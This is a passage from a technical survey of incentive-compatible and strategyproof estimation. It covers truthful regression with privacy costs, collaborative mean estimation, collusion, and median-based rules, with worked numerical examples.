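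The same rule has a much worse equilibrium, in which all ten users always answer yes. Each user then agrees with the majority every time and collects €13.74 without revealing anything, whereas a user who randomizes honestly is left with €7.04 after her privacy cost. The users don't need a secret agreement, because anyone who expects the others to say yes does best by saying yes too.

### Regression with users who may lie

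In *Truthful Linear Regression*, Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2015) also compare each report with the rest of the data, but the analyst adds the noise. Users send her their values, and she publishes a noisy estimate. She can verify their features, for instance from a medical record, but not the values they report. Each payment is visible only to its recipient.

Cummings and colleagues avoid rewarding conventional answers by assuming a known prior distribution for the regression coefficients. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate a mean, everyone's prior for it has mean 0 and variance 1, and individual results vary around it with variance 1. A patient whose result is 4 should then expect the others to average 2. If her payment depended on how close her report was to their average, she would do best to report 2. Cummings and colleagues instead convert her report into the forecast it implies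 and compare that with the others' results. A report of 4 becomes a forecast of 2, which matches what she expects, while a report of 2 becomes a forecast of 1 and lowers her expected payment.

A user's payment is a − b(p − 2pq + q²), where p is the prediction from other users' data and q is the forecast implied by her report. Her expected payment is highest when q equals the value she expects for p. To keep a user's own data out of p, the analyst splits the users at random into two groups and judges each group's reports against an estimate from the other group.

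Adding a fixed amount of noise cannot make an ordinary regression estimate private, because one person's value can change the estimate by an unlimited amount. The analyst instead uses ridge regression, which limits each person's influence by pulling the coefficients towards zero. But ridge estimates are biased, and a biased prediction gives users a reason to distort their reports. The bias disappears as the number of users grows, provided that the pull towards zero grows more slowly.

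Their main theorem has an adjustable exponent δ. Suppose user i's privacy cost is at most cᵢε², and the share of users with cᵢ above t is at most t^(−k) for some k above 1. Then for any positive δ below k/(2 + 2k), the results with n users have the following orders.

| Quantity | Order for n users | With δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy level ε | n^(−1+δ) | n^(−0.7) |
| Expected squared error | n^(−δ) | n^(−0.3) |
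| Share of users who may lie or stay out | n^(−δ) | n^(−0.3) |
| Total payments | n^(−1/2+δ) | n^(−0.2) |

When k is 2, δ can be 0.3. At that rate, halving the error takes about ten times as many users. An analyst with a larger budget can do better.

The total bill goes to zero because each person's privacy loss shrinks so fast, but this depends on the quadratic bound on privacy costs. If costs were linear in ε, as much of the literature assumes, the total privacy loss would be of order n × n^(−1+δ) = n^δ, which grows with the size of the study. Users would then refuse the payments on offer. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed cost of taking part, even the time it takes to fill in a form, would also keep the bill from going to zero.

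The guarantee of honesty is also only approximate. The proof limits a user's gain from lying to order n^(−3/2+δ), the same order as her whole payment. Both are tiny in a large study, so the result depends on people being honest when lying would gain them almost nothing.

### Returning a worse estimate

An analyst with no money to pay participants can reward them with the estimate itself. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies a setting without privacy concerns, in which organisations each want to know the mean of the same normal distribution and can take measurements at a fixed price. Each organisation wants to minimise the sum of its squared error and its spending on measurements.

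Suppose measurements have variance 1 and cost 0.01 each. An organisation working alone takes 10, for a total cost of 0.2. If 25 organisations pool their data, they minimise their combined cost by taking 2 measurements each, and the cost per organisation falls to 0.04. But an organisation that takes none and uses the others' 48 measurements has a cost of 0.021. At equilibrium, simple pooling produces 10 measurements in total, the same number one organisation would take alone.

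Sharing the data only with organisations that submit enough of it does not help, because an organisation can submit made-up measurements, collect everyone else's data and then discard the fakes. To make the fakes look plausible, it can take one real measurement, fit a distribution to it and generate the rest from that distribution.

The scheme of Chen and colleagues splits the other organisations' data into two parts. It returns one part untouched and adds noise to the other, in proportion to how far the submitted data differ from the untouched part. Generating extra values from one real measurement does not help, because their average still contains that measurement's error. If the untouched part has 24 measurements, the expected squared difference from it is 0.54 for two real measurements and 1.04 for one real measurement and a copy, so an organisation that submits the copy can expect noisier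 data in return.

Each organisation then combines its own data with both returned parts, using weights that Chen and colleagues prove are optimal in the worst case. The weights matter for incentives because, if the scheme assumed that everyone would take a simple average, an organisation could take fewer measurements and make up for it by using better weights.

At the resulting equilibrium, every organisation takes enough measurements and submits them honestly, none does worse than it would alone, and the combined cost is at most twice the lowest possible. In the example, the average cost per organisation is at most 0.08, compared with 0.2 when working alone. With four organisations or fewer, the factor of two does not by itself guarantee an improvement over working alone. The guarantees are slightly weaker when the data are not normally distributed or there are several means to estimate.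 When organisations have fewer ways to cheat, Chen and colleagues can achieve essentially the lowest possible combined cost.

We can try a simpler version of the idea on the ten users with privacy cost λ². The analyst takes the plain average and gives each user her own copy, with added noise whose variance is k times the squared gap between her report and the average of the others' reports. Each user then has the same incentives as under a money penalty of k, so she sets 2λ³ = k + 0.01.

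| k | Precision of each report | Variance of the analyst's estimate | Total cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 | 0.585 | 0.614 |
| 0.018 | 0.240 | 0.417 | 0.556 |
| 0.09 | 0.368 | 0.271 | 0.679 |

Both sides are better off if the analyst adds a little noise to the estimate she shares with users. Adding enough to push users to the planner's precision leaves them worse off than free-riding did, because the accuracy she destroys is lost, whereas a money penalty would go to someone else. An analyst who keeps the clean estimate for herself may not mind this loss, but users might. Like excluding outsiders, this method doesn't work for a study that has to publish its results.

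### Collusion and shared errors

All these checks compare a user with other users and rely on their errors being independent. In the derivation for Cai and colleagues, independence removes the product of the user's error and the prediction's error. If the two errors tend to have the same sign, the gap is smaller than it should be for that amount of noise.

Users can arrange this deliberately. If all ten add the same random number to their results, it doesn't change the gaps between them, so nobody pays a penalty for it. But if the shared number has variance 100, it adds 100 to the variance of the estimate.

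Smaller groups gain less from sharing their noise but can still harm the estimate. Suppose a tenth of the users in a study of 1,000 share their noise. For each member of the group, the penalty for that noise falls by about 19%, because the prediction now contains a tenth of it. But the shared noise does not average out as the study grows. If everyone reports with variance 2.7, nearly all of it added noise, the plain average would have a variance of 0.0027 if their noise were independent, but the shared noise alone adds about 0.027.

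This can happen without anyone cheating. If one laboratory with a badly calibrated machine tests every patient, the results will agree closely but all be wrong. These data would count as excellent under both the payments of Cai and colleagues and the cross-check of Chen and colleagues.

Corrupting the estimates has its own weakness, because users can share the ones they receive. If the ten users average their separately corrupted copies, they remove nine tenths of the added noise and lose most of their incentive to provide precise data.

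A few trusted reports help with most of these problems. Westenbroek and colleagues mention work in which the analyst judges everyone against a source she trusts, and Cai and colleagues note that she can use a true value if she later observes it. The trusted report does not have to be very precise. If the analyst compares each of the ten users with one trusted report of variance 1, instead of the average of the other nine, the expected penalty rises from 0.302 to 0.371, so she raises the constant a from 0.437 to 0.507. The multiplier b stays at 0.1, and users choose the same precision as before. Noise that the users share now adds fully to their penalties. For a regression, the trusted reports must be numerous and varied enough to estimate every coefficient, and they must not come from the laboratory with the faulty machine.

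## When users want to move the estimate

Users who add noise to protect their privacy still want an accurate estimate. Other users want an estimate close to their own value, and they exaggerate to get it. The fashion chain Zara, for example, forecasts demand partly from its store managers' requests. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) cites researchers who believed that managers often asked for more than they needed when a popular item was scarce.

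Suppose three users have values 0, 4 and 10, and the analyst takes the mean, which is 4.67. If the third user adds noise with mean zero, the estimate varies more but still averages 4.67. If she reports 16 instead, the mean rises to 6.67, and if she reports 26, it rises to 10, the estimate she wants. The median is 4 in all these cases. She could move the median only by reporting a number below 4, which would take it further from her value.

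The remedies for noise don't work against exaggeration. GLS gives more weight to precise reports, so a user who exaggerates will also claim that her report is precise. Fixed weights can draw better data from reluctant users, but they let her calculate how far to exaggerate. With a weight of one third, she adds three units to her report for every unit she wants to move the estimate. Recruiting more users shrinks each one's weight, but she can exaggerate more to make up for it.

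### Strategyproof regression

A rule is strategyproof if no user can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is group strategyproof if no group can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. The work on regression assumes that features are public and that each user cares only about how close the fitted value at her own features is to her true value. These models don't cover a patient who wants the study to find a small effect of age, whatever it predicts for her.

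Dekel and colleagues prove that fitting a line by least absolute errors is group strategyproof, provided the analyst fixes a rule for breaking ties. If a user's point is above the line and she moves it higher, the total absolute error of every nearby line rises by the same amount, so the best line stays where it is. Under least squares, moving the point farther away shifts the line toward it. With two users whose values are 2 and 0, the least-squares estimate is 1, but the first user can raise it to 2 by reporting 4.

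Users may also care about many points, as experts do when they rate web pages for a search engine. With VCG payments, these users can gain very little by lying if the analyst samples enough points, as Dekel and colleagues show. Dekel and colleagues also give a rule without payments that, for some simple classes of functions, keeps the users' total loss within three times the minimum.

Perote and Perote-Pena (2003), in *Strategy-Proof Estimators for Simple Regression*, proposed a family of rules that choose a line by taking medians of the angles between users' points. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, found a mistake in the proof that these rules are strategyproof and gave counterexamples. In one, a user whose true value is 3 understates it as 1.8, which raises the fitted value at her features from 1 to 1.8.

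Some methods in the family still work under stricter conditions, including the resistant line, a method from the statistics literature. The analyst splits users into a left and a right group by a public feature such as age, and draws the line that makes the median residual zero in each group. To see why lying fails, suppose some users lie and the line changes. Two different lines cross at most once, so in at least one group the new line is above the old one for everybody, or below it for everybody. Suppose it is above. The median residual in that group can be zero only if someone whose true value was on or below the old line has raised her report. The line has moved away from her true value, so at least one liar is worse off.

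Chen and colleagues extend the method to d features by using d + 1 groups, which must be far enough apart that a flat boundary can separate any of them from the others. They do not know whether such groups can always include a fixed share of the users when there are two or more features. If not, the rule may have to ignore most of the data. Chen and colleagues also show that least absolute errors stays group strategyproof if the analyst adds a convex penalty on the coefficients or weights users by their public features.

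Strategyproofness reduces accuracy. For four or more users, there are features for which every strategyproof rule sometimes produces at least twice the squared residuals of OLS. Suppose three users have feature values 1, 2 and 3 and true value 0, and a fourth has feature value 3.15 and true value 1. OLS fits her point only partly and leaves squared residuals of 0.5 in total. A line through her point leaves at least 1, and a line fitted only to the other three users leaves 1. A strategyproof rule cannot fit her point partly for every value she might have, because with the other reports fixed, the fitted value at her features must equal her report over some interval and stay constant on each side of it.

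Least absolute errors can be much worse than this lower bound, with squared residuals up to about n times those of OLS. These ratios measure how well the line fits the users' true values in the worst case, not how well it estimates β. Chen and colleagues leave the estimation problem open.

### Equilibria of exaggerated reports

An analyst could also keep a familiar estimator and predict how users will exaggerate. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, study this for estimators that minimise the sum of residuals raised to some power above 1, plus a convex penalty on the coefficients. These include OLS and ridge regression. Reports must lie between 0 and 1, because otherwise users with opposite aims could exaggerate without end.

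Hossain and Shah prove that an equilibrium always exists and that every equilibrium gives the same fit. In equilibrium, each strategic user either gets exactly the fitted value she wants or has pushed her report to 0 or 1. Hossain and Shah also prove that some strategyproof rule produces the same fit from honest data.

For the plain mean with n strategic users, this rule is the median of the n true values and n + 1 fixed numbers, called phantoms, spaced evenly across the range of allowed reports. Hossain and Shah take this form from earlier work. Suppose three users have the values 0, 4 and 10 and can report anything from 0 to 10. The phantoms are 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10, and the median of all seven numbers is 4. The users produce this estimate by reporting 0, 2 and 10. If they can report up to 30 instead, they report 0, 0 and 30, and the estimate is 10. So the range of reports the analyst accepts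 can matter as much as the estimator.

An analyst who computed the median with phantoms herself would get the same estimate and would also get honest data from users. As with the estimators that reduce privacy noise, this works only if she can commit to her estimator, which here means not switching to the mean.

Hossain and Shah measure the damage by dividing the squared residuals at equilibrium by those of OLS with honest reports. When users estimate a single value without a penalty, the worst ratio is of order n, even if only one user is strategic. For example, suppose one of ten users has value 0.9 and the rest have value 1. If she reports 0, the mean falls only from 0.99 to 0.9, but the squared residuals become ten times as large.

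In regression, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose four users have feature values 0, 0.45, 0.55 and 1 and true values 0, 0.455, 0.545 and 1. The two in the middle exaggerate in opposite directions by reporting 1 and 0, which lowers the OLS slope from 1.00 to 0.89. The squared residuals are 101 times as large, mostly because the line fitted to honest reports fits almost perfectly. Hossain and Shah also prove that the ratio is unbounded when the penalty on the coefficients is strong enough, but their proof uses a penalty so strong that the rule would fit honest data badly too.

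Typical losses are smaller. In one experiment, the mean squared error rose by 27% when a tenth of the users were strategic and doubled when all were. On simulated data, the loss fell as the number of users grew and rose with the number of features, except when there were as many features as users. Least absolute errors did at least as well as the equilibrium of any rule that raises errors to a higher power. But on one real dataset, OLS did better when few users were strategic. *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (2026), which is about choosing a site close to many clients, also considers cases where only some people lie. It points out that with a finite list of possible sites, a deterministic strategyproof rule can choose a site that is worse than the best one by a factor that grows with the number of clients.

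### Choosing a truthful estimator of a mean

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, treat users' values as a random sample and look for the strategyproof rule that best estimates the population mean. They rely on a theorem Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. If a rule is strategyproof, treats all users alike and always gives an estimate within the range of the reports, it must be the median of the n reports and n − 1 values, called phantoms, that the analyst fixes in advance. Putting half the phantoms at minus infinity and half at plus infinity gives the ordinary median.

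The ordinary median does fairly well when values are symmetric around the mean. For Gaussian data, its variance is about π/2 times that of the mean, or 57% higher. With an even number of users, the analyst can do slightly better by moving one phantom to a finite value, but the gain disappears in large samples.

For skewed data, the median may be far from the mean. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, with slightly more than half the users at 0 and the rest at 1. The mean is about 0.5 and the median is 0, so the squared error is about 1/4. Evenly spaced phantoms would give almost exactly the right answer here. Their worst case is a population with half its values at 0 and half at 0.5, where the estimate is 0.5 instead of 0.25, a squared error of 1/16. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule of this kind has a better worst case in large samples.

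The plain mean produces these same phantoms when everyone exaggerates. In a large study, the mean of fully strategic reports therefore has the same worst-case error as the best truthful rule. But this error does not shrink with more data. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and reports can go up to 1, the third of users with values above 1/3 report 1 and the others report 0, so the estimate is 1/3 instead of 0.25. The ordinary median would be correct here, so the best choice depends on what the analyst knows about the shape of the data. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia (2020), in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*, find that knowing the distribution of users' values in advance also helps considerably when users answer multiple-choice questions instead of giving a number.

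### Hiding and exaggerating at once

Users may want to move the estimate as well as hide their values. Using the median limits the effect of exaggerated reports, but its accuracy depends on the shape of the privacy noise. In a large sample of n reports, the median's variance is 1/(4ng²), where g is the density of the reports at their centre. If privacy noise is much larger than inherent noise and everyone adds the same amount, the median's variance is 1.57 times that of the plain average for Gaussian noise and three times for uniform noise. For Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak at its centre, the median's variance is only half that of the average. This is consistent with Aitken's theorem, which covers only weighted sums with fixed weights and so doesn't apply to the median.

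The median can therefore be more accurate than the average when users add a lot of Laplace noise. If the inherent noise is Gaussian with variance 1, this happens once the added Laplace noise has a variance above about 5. For a hundred users whose reports each have a total variance of 27, the median has a variance of 0.20 and the average has a variance of 0.27.

With Gaussian noise, users also choose higher precision under the median than under GLS, because an extra unit of precision from everyone reduces the estimate's variance 1.57 times as much. A hundred users with privacy cost λ² raise their precision by 16%, which lowers the median's variance from 0.43 to 0.37, compared with 0.27 under GLS. The median also tolerates one user who adds enormous noise, because it matters only which side of the median her report falls on, not how far away it is. In the earlier example where such a user raised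 the variance of the plain average to 1.27, the median's variance stays at about 0.37.

Privacy noise weakens the median's resistance to exaggeration. Suppose 60% of users have value 0 and 40% have value 1, and a database adds Laplace noise of variance 2 to every value. The table shows what the estimates approach in a large study, both when all users are honest and when those with value 1 claim to have value 2.

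| | Plain average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest values, no noise | 0.40 | 0 |
| Exaggerated values, no noise | 0.80 | 0 |
| Honest values with noise | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Exaggerated values with noise | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The noise brings the median close to the mean, which corrects the median's error on skewed data, but it also gives users a reason to exaggerate. Noise can move a high value below the median, and a user can make this less likely by reporting an even higher value. The database can limit the damage by rejecting values outside a plausible range before it adds noise.

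When users add the noise themselves, someone who knows her value is above the median can report any other number above the median. This hides her value and leaves the median unchanged, so her two aims do not conflict. The analyst learns only which side of the median she is on.

Weighting the median by precision would help with unequal noise, but only if the analyst can verify the precisions. If three users report 0, 4 and 10, the user who reports 10 can move the weighted median from 4 to 10 by claiming three times the others' precision.

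Research has mostly studied the two motives separately. In their review of earlier work, Chen and colleagues separate models of users with privacy concerns from models of users who want a good fit at their own point. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) combines the motives, for example in people who want a bus stop near their home but would rather not reveal where they live. However, the organiser adds the noise, so users don't choose how much to add. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) also studies where to place facilities, and obtains nearly optimal locations in large populations while making honesty strictly best for each person.

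No published model seems to cover a regression in which users choose their own noise and also want to bias the result. The closest model with user-chosen noise is *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest* (2019). Its players add noise to their own actions and care about both accuracy and how much the other players can learn about them. They do not try to pull an analyst's estimate towards their own values.
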